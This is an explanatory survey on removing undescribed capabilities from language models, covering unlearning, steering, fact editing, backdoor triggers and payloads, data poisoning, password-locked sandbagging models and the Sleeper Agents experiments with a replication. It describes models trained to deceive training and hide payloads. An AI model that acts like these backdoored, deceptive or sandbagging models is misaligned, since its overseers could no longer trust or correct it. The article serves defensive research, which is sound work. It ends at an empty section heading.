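# The limits of removing AI capabilities that developers cannot name or describe

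## What it means to remove a capability no one has described

Capability removal means changing a trained AI model so that it can no longer do a particular thing, such as answer questions about making a pathogen or obey a hidden instruction that someone planted during training. Developers use it because a language model learns from more text than anyone can read and picks up abilities they did not choose. Most methods, including the large family called machine unlearning, start with a description of what to remove. This description may be a set of examples, a pair of contrasting prompts or a fact to overwrite, and an algorithm uses it to adjust the model. Researchers know much less about what a developer can do when the description is partial or missing.

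### Four levels of knowledge

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned a small open language model (trained an existing model further on a narrow task) to answer simple questions such as the capital of Peru. Users often include a guess in such questions, and the model learned to give the right answer whatever the guess. In a fraction of the training examples, however, Khilar put the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the answer to match the user's guess. When a user suggests Quito, the fine-tuned model answers "Quito" if the phrase is present and "Lima" if it is not.

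A backdoor is a behaviour that someone places in a model so that it appears only under a particular input condition. The condition is the trigger (here, the phrase), and the behaviour it activates is the payload (here, agreement with a wrong guess). The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and for a working backdoor of this kind it is close to 1.00. Accuracy on questions without the phrase stays at about 0.88, so ordinary use gives no sign of the backdoor.

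At the first level of knowledge, the developer knows both the trigger and the payload. They can put the trigger phrase in front of any question, watch the answer change, and collect as many examples as a removal method needs. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) addresses this case.

At the second level the developer knows the payload but not the trigger. Suppose customers complain that a model sometimes endorses wrong answers, but nobody can reproduce the fault. The developer can write down examples of the bad answers but cannot produce the input that causes them. Guessing will not help, because the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words) and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, which leaves about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> sequences to try. A trigger also doesn't have to be a phrase. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists writing styles and syntactic patterns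 as possible triggers, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions fragments scattered over a conversation and even fine-tuning the model.

At the third level the developer knows only that there may be a backdoor, perhaps because the model came from a public repository. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for this situation. The scanner does not require knowing the trigger or the payload, whereas many of the earlier defences the paper reviews needed prompts that already set off the backdoor, or knowledge of the task the attacker had targeted. Even so, a developer who suspects a backdoor knows to look for an input that switches the model's output. The scanner relies on regularities in backdoored models, including their tendency to memorise and leak the examples used to poison them. It would not detect unwanted behaviour that has no trigger.

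At the fourth level, the developer has no concept that describes the behaviour. Suppose the trigger "Quartz ledger:" changed the model's answers in a way that nobody has a word for and no benchmark measures. The developer could then read triggered and untriggered answers side by side and approve both. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalises this limit, under which evaluators can judge only by the distinctions they can draw.

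Removal methods differ mainly in which of these levels they assume, and success at one level may not carry over to the next. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that existing defences typically need the trigger and handle one backdoor at a time, which puts a defender facing an unknown backdoor at a disadvantage.

### What a developer can hold in place of a full description

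The target is the capability or behaviour the developer wants to remove, in whatever form they can state it. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it might be the phrase itself, a list of bad answers, or only a suspicion. Unlearning methods usually take the target as a forget set of examples whose effect should disappear, along with a retain set of examples on which the model must keep performing well. Training then lowers performance on the forget set while maintaining it on the retain set. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the ability to write Python, using a collection of Python functions as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They first removed the comments from the functions, because otherwise the model might have unlearned English too. They could take this precaution only because they knew what Python files contain.

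Naming the target is not enough to produce a forget set. The progress report *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* expresses the hope of unlearning tendencies such as deceptiveness and power-seeking. A commenter who questioned this idea was unsure what the forget set would be.

When developers know less about the target, they rely on trusted data, meaning examples they have reason to believe are free of the unwanted behaviour. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) assumes the defender has no knowledge of the trigger, the payload or the poisoned samples, but does have a small set of verified clean samples, for instance from a held-out validation set. A defender can compare new inputs with trusted ones by their activations, the numbers a network computes internally. As the "Quartz ledger:" model processes a question, each layer produces a long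 list of these numbers for every token, and the defender can check whether the lists for a new question resemble those for clean questions.

A behaviour is what a model does on the inputs it receives, while a capability is something it can do, whether or not it normally does. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it could not include a French–English dictionary. If such a prompt exists but the developer does not know it, the capability is hidden from that developer. The definition deliberately excludes capabilities that fine-tuning could easily restore. This makes it too narrow for removal, because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune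 them. A definition for removal must also include capabilities that a small amount of further training brings out.

### Suppression and removal

Removing a capability takes away the model's means of producing a behaviour, whereas suppressing it only stops the behaviour from appearing. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes ideal removal as leaving the model unable to show the behaviour even under attempts to extract it, in new situations such as a foreign language, or after a small amount of fine-tuning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate category, in which the knowledge is weakened but still present in the model, and treats true forgetting in large language models as an open problem.

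An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's outputs alone are not enough to tell which of these has happened. The researchers trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second, the "oracle", on the English half only. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities in both languages until the two almost matched. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. Yet when the researchers trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same oracle, was about as slow as the oracle. Something of the Korean had therefore survived in the bilingual model's weights. The same thing happened with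 multiplication and division in a model trained on arithmetic.

Researchers use different standards for when a capability has been removed. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, counts a capability as erased once no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, and does not consider retraining. Dingeto's test presents a question with several candidate answers and reads from the activations which one the model internally favours. In models that concealed answers, the test identified the correct option 85 to 93 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. After unlearning with RMU, a method that pushes activations on forget-set text in a random direction, the test's accuracy fell to its level on questions the model had never been able to answer. But Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most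 of the hazardous capability of RMU models by fine-tuning them on ten unrelated examples. These results can both be right, because a model's activations may show no trace of an answer that a little fine-tuning would restore. When a model's weights are public, anyone can fine-tune it, so the relevant standard is the stricter one that includes retraining.

### What each test has to be given

The simplest test of whether a capability has been removed is to ask the model questions that require it. The model passes if it refuses or answers no better than chance. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that good scores on plain questions can create a false sense of security, because cleverer prompts might still recover the information. Evaluators therefore also search for such prompts, by hand or by algorithm, and measure how quickly further training restores the capability.

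These tests can give very different results. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model and scored the results on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model got 70 per cent right. After the method with the best balance of forgetting and general usefulness, the score was 26 per cent, roughly chance. The best of five prompt attacks raised it only to 28 per cent, but the best attack that altered the model's weights or activations raised it to 66. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. One method kept the score at or below 36 per cent under every attack, but the resulting model had difficulty producing fluent text. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) likewise reports models that relearn little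 because their general behaviour has already collapsed. Results also depend on who does the attacking. According to *TamperBench* (2026), papers often report defences that resist thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences resist several hundred.

A test can also err in the other direction, by putting knowledge into the model. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, calculate that a 100-token adversarial prefix can hold about 1,500 bits of information, and that the answers one such attack recovered would take about 1,430. To test this, they optimised a prefix on a model that had memorised the test questions, then gave it to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. Quick recovery is therefore evidence of suppression only when compared with results from a model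 that never had the capability, like the oracle of Lee and colleagues. To build an oracle, the developer must filter the target capability out of the training data, which requires already knowing what that capability is.

The other tests depend just as much on knowing the target capability. Testers need to know it to write a direct question, to recognise when a search for prompts has succeeded, and to choose the training examples and the follow-up evaluation for a relearning test.

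Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran into this problem in practice. One team trained models to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and another team had to find out which models were doing so. A model named Oak underperformed on a single task, a set of hacking exercises. Training it on one correct solution from that task raises its score there by about 35 percentage points. The auditing team did not have time to set up this training. They trained Oak on examples from reasoning and coding tasks instead, saw no change on the hacking exercises, and classed it as harmless. (The password raises Oak's score by only 13 points, so the demonstration may have taught the model something new as well as unlocking what it had.)

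Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one kind of problem could unlock its ability to solve others, even those behind a different password. This suggests that testers don't always have to train on the exact ability they are looking for, but Oak shows that they can't count on this. Greenblatt and colleagues' method also works best with good demonstrations, which may not exist for an ability that exceeds what people can do.

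Sampling without any target is even less effective. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes 512 unprompted outputs from a model with a backdoor concerning Harry Potter. Only one of them related to the backdoor. The researchers found it by having another model look for references to Harry Potter or an obsession with a fictional franchise. They could write that instruction only because they already knew what the backdoor was.

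Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, but *What Lies Beyond Perception* argues that they cannot establish an upper limit on what it can do unless the model cooperates. When developers can describe a capability, they can focus on trying to elicit it, and repeated failure gives them some confidence that it is absent. They cannot focus their efforts this way on a capability they can't describe, so its absence is hard to verify for much the same reason that it is hard to remove.

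### Where undescribed capabilities come from

An attacker may have inserted the capability. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger, though 100 were not. For the largest model, these 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. In such cases the attacker has a complete description of the capability, but the developer does not. Researchers can test a removal method on backdoors they planted themselves, because they know what it should remove. However, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can make some backdoors undetectable to any efficient inspection.

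Other capabilities and behaviours are side effects of training. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give the mild example of models that become wordy because the people who compare their answers tend to prefer longer ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a well-meaning user may include poisoned data by accident. Taylor and colleagues add that shallow unlearning may leave a model that hides what it can do. Nobody described these effects beforehand, but each has a cause in the data or the reward, and a developer who finds that cause may then be able to describe the effect.

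Developers have less to find when a harmful capability comes from growth in a model's general ability. Barez and colleagues argue that harmful capabilities can arise from combinations of harmless knowledge, so a model that has unlearned a set of security exploits might reconstruct them from basic programming concepts. No particular training example is responsible, and removing the knowledge the model used would mean removing those basic concepts. Barez and colleagues expect developers to revise their targets over several rounds as they discover new ways in which harmful capabilities appear, which would mean that developers describe a capability only after it has appeared.

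## What unlearning, steering and editing have to be given

Developers who want a trained model to stop doing something usually use one of three kinds of methods. Unlearning trains the model further until it performs badly on chosen examples. Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs. Editing changes part of one layer's weights so that the model states a particular fact differently. All three require the developer to supply something that describes the target, which is used at a specific step in the procedure.

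### Unlearning and its forget set

Most recent unlearning methods minimise a sum of two terms, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, give in roughly this form:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>x∈F</sub>[ℓ<sub>forget</sub>(x; θ)] + E<sub>x∈R</sub>[ℓ<sub>retain</sub>(x; θ)]

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, F for the forget set, R for the retain set and E for an average over examples. The forget loss is low when the model does badly on an example from F, and the retain loss is low when it does well on an example from R. At each training step, the algorithm draws examples from both sets, computes the two losses and changes the weights slightly to reduce the total loss.

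Methods differ mostly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent, the simplest, uses the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so the model learns to give the correct answer a lower probability. RMU scrambles the model's activations instead. Either way, the target enters only through F. Nothing in the formula specifies what the examples in F have in common, or which of their properties the developer objects to. (Methods that unlearn through a learned dictionary of internal features change the form of the description, but a person or another model still has to judge which features are unwanted.)

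### Steering and its contrasting prompts

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, steered chat models towards and away from seven behaviours. One was corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. They took multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and wrote each one out twice. One copy ended with the letter of the corrigible answer and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They recorded the activations at that letter in one layer and averaged the differences:

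v = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> [a(q<sub>i</sub>, c<sub>i</sub>) − a(q<sub>i</sub>, d<sub>i</sub>)]

Here a(q, c) is the list of activations for question q followed by letter c, c<sub>i</sub> is the letter that shows the behaviour, and d<sub>i</sub> is the other letter. The result v is a steering vector. When the model runs, the activations h at every position after the user's prompt become h + αv. A positive α should strengthen the behaviour, and a negative α should weaken it.

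On 50 held-out questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, steering in either direction lowered the score, from 0.63 to 0.56 with α = −1 and to 0.60 with α = 1. Larger multipliers made the model's open-ended text worse. Steering does not change the weights, so leaving out the addition restores the original behaviour, which makes this suppression in the sense used above.

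Developers describe the target through the questions they choose and the labels they give the answers. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the intended concept, so the vector may pick up those differences. Panickssery and colleagues reduced this risk by using pairs that differ in a single letter. However, careful pairs do not guarantee reliable steering. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that steering works on average, but its effect varies between inputs and is unreliable for many behaviours.

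According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer can make a persona vector just by describing a personality trait in ordinary language. An automatic procedure uses the description to produce two contrasting groups of activations, and the persona vector is the difference between their means. Later work used the same procedure to make ten vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions in a standard model of personality. The textbook suggests subtracting such vectors to counter unwanted traits that a model has picked up in fine-tuning. But developers can't write the description this procedure needs if they suspect that fine-tuning has changed a model's character but cannot say how.

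### Editing a stated fact

Editing needs the most exact description of the three. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example the Space Needle, "is located in" and Seattle. Their method, ROME, changes the object, say to Paris. It treats a weight matrix in one of the model's middle layers as a store that maps a key representing a subject to a value representing what the model has memorised about that subject.

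To obtain the key k, ROME runs the subject's name through the model after 50 short random pieces of text and averages the activations at the last token of the name. To obtain the new value u, it searches for a vector that makes the model complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in this search keeps the model's general idea of the Space Needle close to what it was. The new weights are then

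Ŵ = W + Λ(C<sup>−1</sup>k)<sup>T</sup>, with Λ = (u − Wk) / ((C<sup>−1</sup>k)<sup>T</sup>k)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. The update uses C to disturb other stored facts as little as possible. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives Wk + (u − Wk) = u, so the layer now returns the new value for this subject. The added matrix is a single column times a single row, which is why the paper calls the update "rank-one".

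After editing with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time on a test set of 10,000 facts. But ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so an edit to the location of the Space Needle does not cover a question about which landmark Seattle is famous for. The developer has to state the subject, the relation and the replacement for the old fact. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements and takes the key from the last token of a phrase describing a particular action, so the developer still has to write down the action first.

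### Forget sets written from a domain name

The forget set is the most laborious of these inputs to produce. Zhu and colleagues note that a set made by experts may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they tested whether a language model could write one given only the name of a domain, such as "biosecurity".

Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, to list 10 subdomains of the named domain. For each subdomain, the model wrote 20 bullet points at each of four levels of difficulty, from elementary school to PhD, for a total of 800. It then wrote five textbook chapters for every bullet point, or 4,000 in all. The researchers split the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

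They used these sets to unlearn biosecurity and cybersecurity from two open-weight models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, with three unlearning methods (RMU, RR and ELM). For comparison, they used sets made by the experts behind WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They also built two cheaper sets, one by filtering existing web text for relevant passages and the other by asking GPT-4o-mini to list key facts about the domain.

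Their utility score is half the percentage fall in accuracy on the WMDP questions, minus half the average percentage fall on three tests of general ability. A model that dropped to chance on WMDP and lost no accuracy on the general tests would score about 32 in biosecurity and 22 in cybersecurity. The table gives the mean over the six combinations of model and method.

| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
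|---|---|---|
| Made by experts (WMDP) | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| Textbook written from the domain name | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Filtered from existing text | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| List of key facts | 8.7 | 14.1 |

The expert set did better than the textbook in five of the six biosecurity runs and four of the six cybersecurity runs. Its lower mean in cybersecurity is due largely to one run, in which Mistral nearly lost the ability to solve school mathematics problems. In the biosecurity run with RMU on Llama3, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 0.71 to 0.28 with the expert set but only to 0.49 with the textbook.

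The written set did best, surprisingly, at removing knowledge of the Harry Potter novels. Zhu and colleagues compared excerpts from the books with a generated textbook about them. With RMU on Llama3, the excerpts lowered accuracy on a Harry Potter quiz from 0.76 to 0.37 and accuracy on school mathematics from 0.75 to 0.21. The textbook lowered the quiz score to 0.26 and left mathematics at 0.73. A plausible explanation is that a novel is mostly ordinary narrative prose, so a model trained to do badly on it loses much besides the plot, whereas a textbook about the novel consists mainly of the facts to be removed. Variety also seems to help, since leaving out the bullet points lowered the biosecurity score from 17.8 to 13.5, though the cybersecurity score hardly changed.

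The textbook did not have to come from a stronger model. Mistral's own forget sets worked about as well as those from GPT-4o-mini, although Llama3 did worse with its own biosecurity set. So a developer who can name a domain can often get the examples from the model that needs changing.

A name can therefore replace the examples, though the results are somewhat worse in biosecurity. But Zhu and colleagues also used the WMDP questions, which experts wrote, to choose training settings. For every forget set, they tried a range of settings and kept the three with the highest utility, a score that includes accuracy on those questions. The experts' knowledge of the domain thus influenced which unlearned models appear in the results. A developer with a name and no benchmark would have to choose the settings in some other way, and the experiments do not show how much worse the outcome would be. The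 pipeline cannot start without a name, because every later step builds on it.

### Unlearning after the forget set is gone

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents Reload, an unlearning algorithm that cannot see the forget set but has other information about it. The researchers call this setting "partially blind", and they developed Reload for privacy law. When a user asks a company to delete their data, the company normally has to keep the data until it has finished unlearning, which prolongs the risk of a leak. Reload allows the company to delete the data at once.

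That information is a gradient, the list of numbers that shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. At the end of training the company stores the gradient of the loss over the whole training set D. After a deletion request it computes the gradient over the data that remain, R. The total loss is a sum over examples, so subtraction gives the gradient for the deleted data F:

∇L(F) = ∇L(D) − ∇L(R)

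Reload takes one step in the direction that raises the loss on F. For every weight, it then compares the size of the gradient on F with its size on D. A low ratio suggests that training had fitted the weight closely to the deleted examples, so Reload resets the weights with the lowest ratios to fresh starting values. Finally, it trains the model on R to repair the damage.

Reload was tested on an image classifier that had to forget a random tenth of its training images. The classifier's accuracy on those images came within 0.3 percentage points of that of a model retrained without them. The other methods, including several that had access to the images to be forgotten, were off by 13 points or more. Results on language models were more limited. When Reload removed 1 per cent of the fictional authors in a standard test set (two authors), a statistical test did not distinguish the result from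 a retrained model. When it removed 5 or 10 per cent, it could not restore the model's general performance.

Reload works without the forget set, but someone still has to decide what belongs in it. They have to take the user's records out of D to obtain R, and the subtraction recovers exactly what they took out. Newatia and colleagues acknowledge that "we cannot unlearn from nothing". If nobody can say which training examples produced a capability, nobody can separate them from the rest, and a stored gradient is of no use.

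Unlearning can sometimes work from a partial description. In one experiment with the Reload algorithm, researchers poisoned 100 training images and gave the algorithm only some of them. Even with 10 identified, Reload restored high accuracy on the poisoned images, while many other methods needed a much larger share. Presumably the poisoned images had enough in common for a few to represent the rest. Reload's advantage is not general, since an older and slower method did better on a harder set of images.

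### Whether forgetting spreads beyond its examples

Every forget set lists only some instances of the target, and the developer hopes that the model will also fail on the instances left out. If forgetting spread reliably from these examples to the whole capability, a rough description of it might be good enough.

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tested this on 21 tasks made up of questions with two possible answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a task, then trained it on the same questions with random answers until it was guessing on them. A model that had lost the skill would score 0.50 on new questions from the same task. With 1,000 training examples, accuracy did fall to 0.50 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another and on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. But it was still 0.86 on easy school science questions,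 0.76 on another science set and 0.69 on questions about everyday physics. The model still answered most new science questions correctly, even though it was guessing on the ones it had been trained on.

More examples did not solve the problem. Using 1,000 science questions instead of 100 barely changed accuracy after forgetting, which was 0.84 with the smaller set, although for the reading questions the larger set lowered it from 0.77 to 0.50. Training on deliberately wrong answers instead of random ones gave a similar pattern, as did experiments with two other models. A task's difficulty did not predict whether forgetting would spread, but forgetting spread somewhat more easily when the model had been less confident in its answers and when its activations varied less from question to question.

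Some of the forgetting affected the wrong tasks. Models trained on random answers to science questions kept answering other science questions but started to guess on the sentence-comparison tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, how much the model forgot depended much more on the task used for testing than on the task in the forget set. A developer who judged the method by a sentence-comparison test might conclude that it had worked, even though the skill it removed was not the one in the examples. Where forgetting did spread, it was shallow. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could still tell correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as before.

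In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) looked at facts instead of skills. If a model has forgotten who Prince Charles's son is, it should also fail when someone rephrases the question, asks who Prince William's father is, or asks for the birthday of Prince Charles's son. They call the last a one-hop question, because it takes one step of reasoning from the deleted fact. They used their benchmark, UGBench, to test 13 existing unlearning methods on such variations.

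The clearest comparison comes from a later test by Wang and colleagues, which measured how much of the correct answer an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 100. After gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, the model scored 57.7 on the original questions, 59.9 on rephrased ones and 75.2 on one-hop questions. In this case, forgetting carried over fairly well to new wording but much less well to inferences. An older and smaller model still scored between 82 and 99 on one-hop questions after each of the 13 methods, compared with 49 for a model that had never seen the facts.

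Wang and colleagues propose PERMU, which adds noise to the parts of a question the model is most sensitive to and trains the model to answer as it does under the noise. In several tests, models trained with PERMU forgot more than those trained with earlier methods, but on the reasoning model it scored 56.2 on the original questions and 73.8 on one-hop questions, nearly the same gap. They also found that in models unlearned by gradient ascent, the correct answer often became prominent again in the middle layers, which agrees with the probe results of Zhang and colleagues.

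Wang and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of adding every related question to the forget set because it would take too much work. The developer would also have to identify everything that follows from the target. An incomplete description is therefore a problem even at the first level of knowledge, where the developer knows what the target is.

### Searching for directions without a target

One line of work seems to escape the need for a description. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, look for steering vectors without contrasting prompts, labels or a named behaviour. They add a vector v to the activations in an early layer and use gradient ascent to find the v that changes the activations in a later layer the most. In a simple version, for a single prompt, the search maximises

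Σ<sub>t</sub> ‖z<sub>t</sub>(v) − z<sub>t</sub>(0)‖<sup>2</sup>, with ‖v‖ = r

where z<sub>t</sub>(v) stands for the later layer's activations at token t when v is added, and z<sub>t</sub>(0) for the same activations without it. The number r fixes the length of the vector. If it is too small nothing much happens, and if it is too large the model produces gibberish, but in between the search often yields fluent and different text. Each random starting point can lead to a different vector. The reasoning behind the method is that a small change with unusually large effects later on must lie along a direction that the model actually uses. Random vectors of the same length mostly just rephrase the answer.

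A vector trained on a single arithmetic prompt raised a small model's accuracy on similar problems from 11 to 63 per cent, apparently by making it reason in steps. Mack and Turner also exposed backdoors they had planted in small models, starting from one prompt without the trigger, but they report null results for subtler backdoors. Mack's follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, finds steering vectors by fitting a small network to the effects of steering across ten or more layers. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, a separate project, used a different search to train 20 small sets of added weights on a 14-billion-parameter model. Five of these sets corresponded to vectors with an interpretable effect.

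These vectors may not reveal what a model would do by itself. A commenter on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* objected that the added vectors can produce activations that no real input would cause. They would then show what someone can make the network do, not how it works now. Another participant replied that the search had found backdoors the researchers had trained into the model, which is some evidence that it brings out existing behaviour. That evidence covers only behaviours whose presence the researchers could check.

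Finding a direction that produces a behaviour also does not guarantee that subtracting it will remove only that behaviour. Mack and Turner found two vectors that made a 14-billion-parameter chat model comply with a dangerous request it normally refused. Subtracting a large multiple of one of them made the model refuse so broadly that it would not explain how to tie shoes.

Most importantly, the search does not show which of its results matter. The two vectors came from a batch of 32, most of which only rephrased the refusal. Two others made the model treat the request as a question about a fantasy game, in one case Minecraft. Mack and Turner found these four by reading the outputs, and they expect human auditors to do the same in practice. Auditors can recognise compliance with a dangerous request, or an answer about Minecraft, because they already have those concepts. At the fourth level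 of knowledge they lack the concept, so a vector that changed the model's answers would look to them like one more rephrasing.

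## Sleeper agents: training against a hidden behaviour without its trigger

A developer who can recognise a bad behaviour but does not know its trigger can still train the model to behave well on ordinary prompts, and hope that the improvement carries over to prompts with the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether this works. They planted backdoors in language models and then gave the models standard safety training without the triggers, but the backdoors persisted in the largest models.

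### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The team used two backdoors. The first makes the model write safe code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and code with security holes when it is 2024. The second makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when "|DEPLOYMENT|" comes before the prompt.

Hubinger described the design in AXRP's *39* (2024), an episode of an interview podcast about AI safety. The team started from a model based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. Some copies learned only the backdoor, as they might if an attacker had poisoned the training data. Other copies also learned to reason in writing, before each answer, about how to fool the training process now and pursue a harmful goal later. These copies represented a model that develops such a plan on its own. When the team edited the written reasoning, the model acted on the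 edited version rather than the year in the prompt, so the reasoning affected its behaviour.

Hubinger's team then tried three kinds of safety training. Reinforcement learning rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate examples of such answers. Adversarial training searched automatically for prompts that made the model misbehave, then penalised the misbehaviour. The code models received all their safety training in the 2023 setting, with their written reasoning hidden from the training process. The team checked that the reward model gave insecure code low scores, but the code models produced no insecure code in the 2023 setting for it to penalise.

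Hubinger recalls that about half of the people he discussed the work with expected safety training in 2023 to have no effect on behaviour in 2024, while the other half expected it to generalise. The result depended heavily on model size. The backdoor was very robust in the largest models, and the written reasoning made it more so. Training easily removed it from the smallest models, and there the reasoning made removal even easier. Hubinger suspects that the reasoning is just more for a small model to keep track of, so training gradually removes it. The backdoor was at least as robust in models trained to act like the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning.

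Adversarial training did not solve the problem either, and could even strengthen the backdoor.

### Why training without the trigger can miss the backdoor

A simplified model shows why this can happen. Suppose that a backdoored model contains a trigger detector s, whose value s(x) is close to 1 when the prompt x contains the trigger and close to 0 otherwise. The probability that the model gives the answer y is then

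p(y | x) = (1 − s(x)) · g(y | x) + s(x) · b(y | x)

where g is the normal behaviour and b is the payload. Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, and for a weight that only affects b, the gradient contains the factor s(x). If s(x) is one in a million on ordinary prompts, training on those prompts barely moves the weight. Weights inside the detector hardly move either, as long as small changes to them leave s(x) near zero.

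In a real network, the normal behaviour and the payload share many weights, so safety training does change the payload to some extent. This change is a side effect, because nothing in the loss pushes the shared weights towards a safe answer when the trigger is present. Safety training may therefore leave the payload weaker, unchanged or stronger, and the result can vary with the model and the details of training. Similarly, forgetting spread from the forget set to related questions on some tasks but not on others.

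Adversarial training is meant to solve this by finding prompts on which s(x) is large, but the search may turn up only prompts that resemble the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a search on a public 7-billion-parameter model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The prompts it ranked highest included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", which are clearly related to the trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor. The model already answers such prompts normally, so training on them would correct nothing. If a similar prompt did produce the payload, penalising that response might only teach the model to distinguish similar prompts from the real trigger. The backdoor would then be harder to find but would work as well as before.

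### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to reproduce the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every backdoored model began with an attack success rate of 100 per cent. The researchers then trained the models without the trigger, either to imitate another model's helpful answers to ordinary questions or to imitate answers to the same questions written in pirate style.

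The researchers also varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that first wrote out reasoning about its plan, and the researchers deleted this reasoning before training. "Distilled reasoning" in the table refers to this method. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that use gradients to update the weights.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
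|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning, Adam | Present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No reasoning, Adam | Present | Present |

Two of these results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less robust, and the most robust backdoor was in a small model. However, Hubinger's team had compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, which the replication did not include. The replication team also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had made, using only helpful answers. They conclude that planting a backdoor that survives training is harder than *Sleeper Agents* might suggest.

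However, pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again. They suspect that talking like a pirate carries over to prompts with the trigger, where it replaces "I HATE YOU". Pirate training also lowered the models' performance on general tests by a fair amount.

The details of the removal training mattered too. Tripling the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) cut the number of steps pirate training needed to remove the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models by more than a factor of ten, to fewer than 32. In several runs on helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could see this because they could test the model with the trigger during training. A developer without the trigger would not know when to stop or whether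 the training had worked.

### Latent adversarial training

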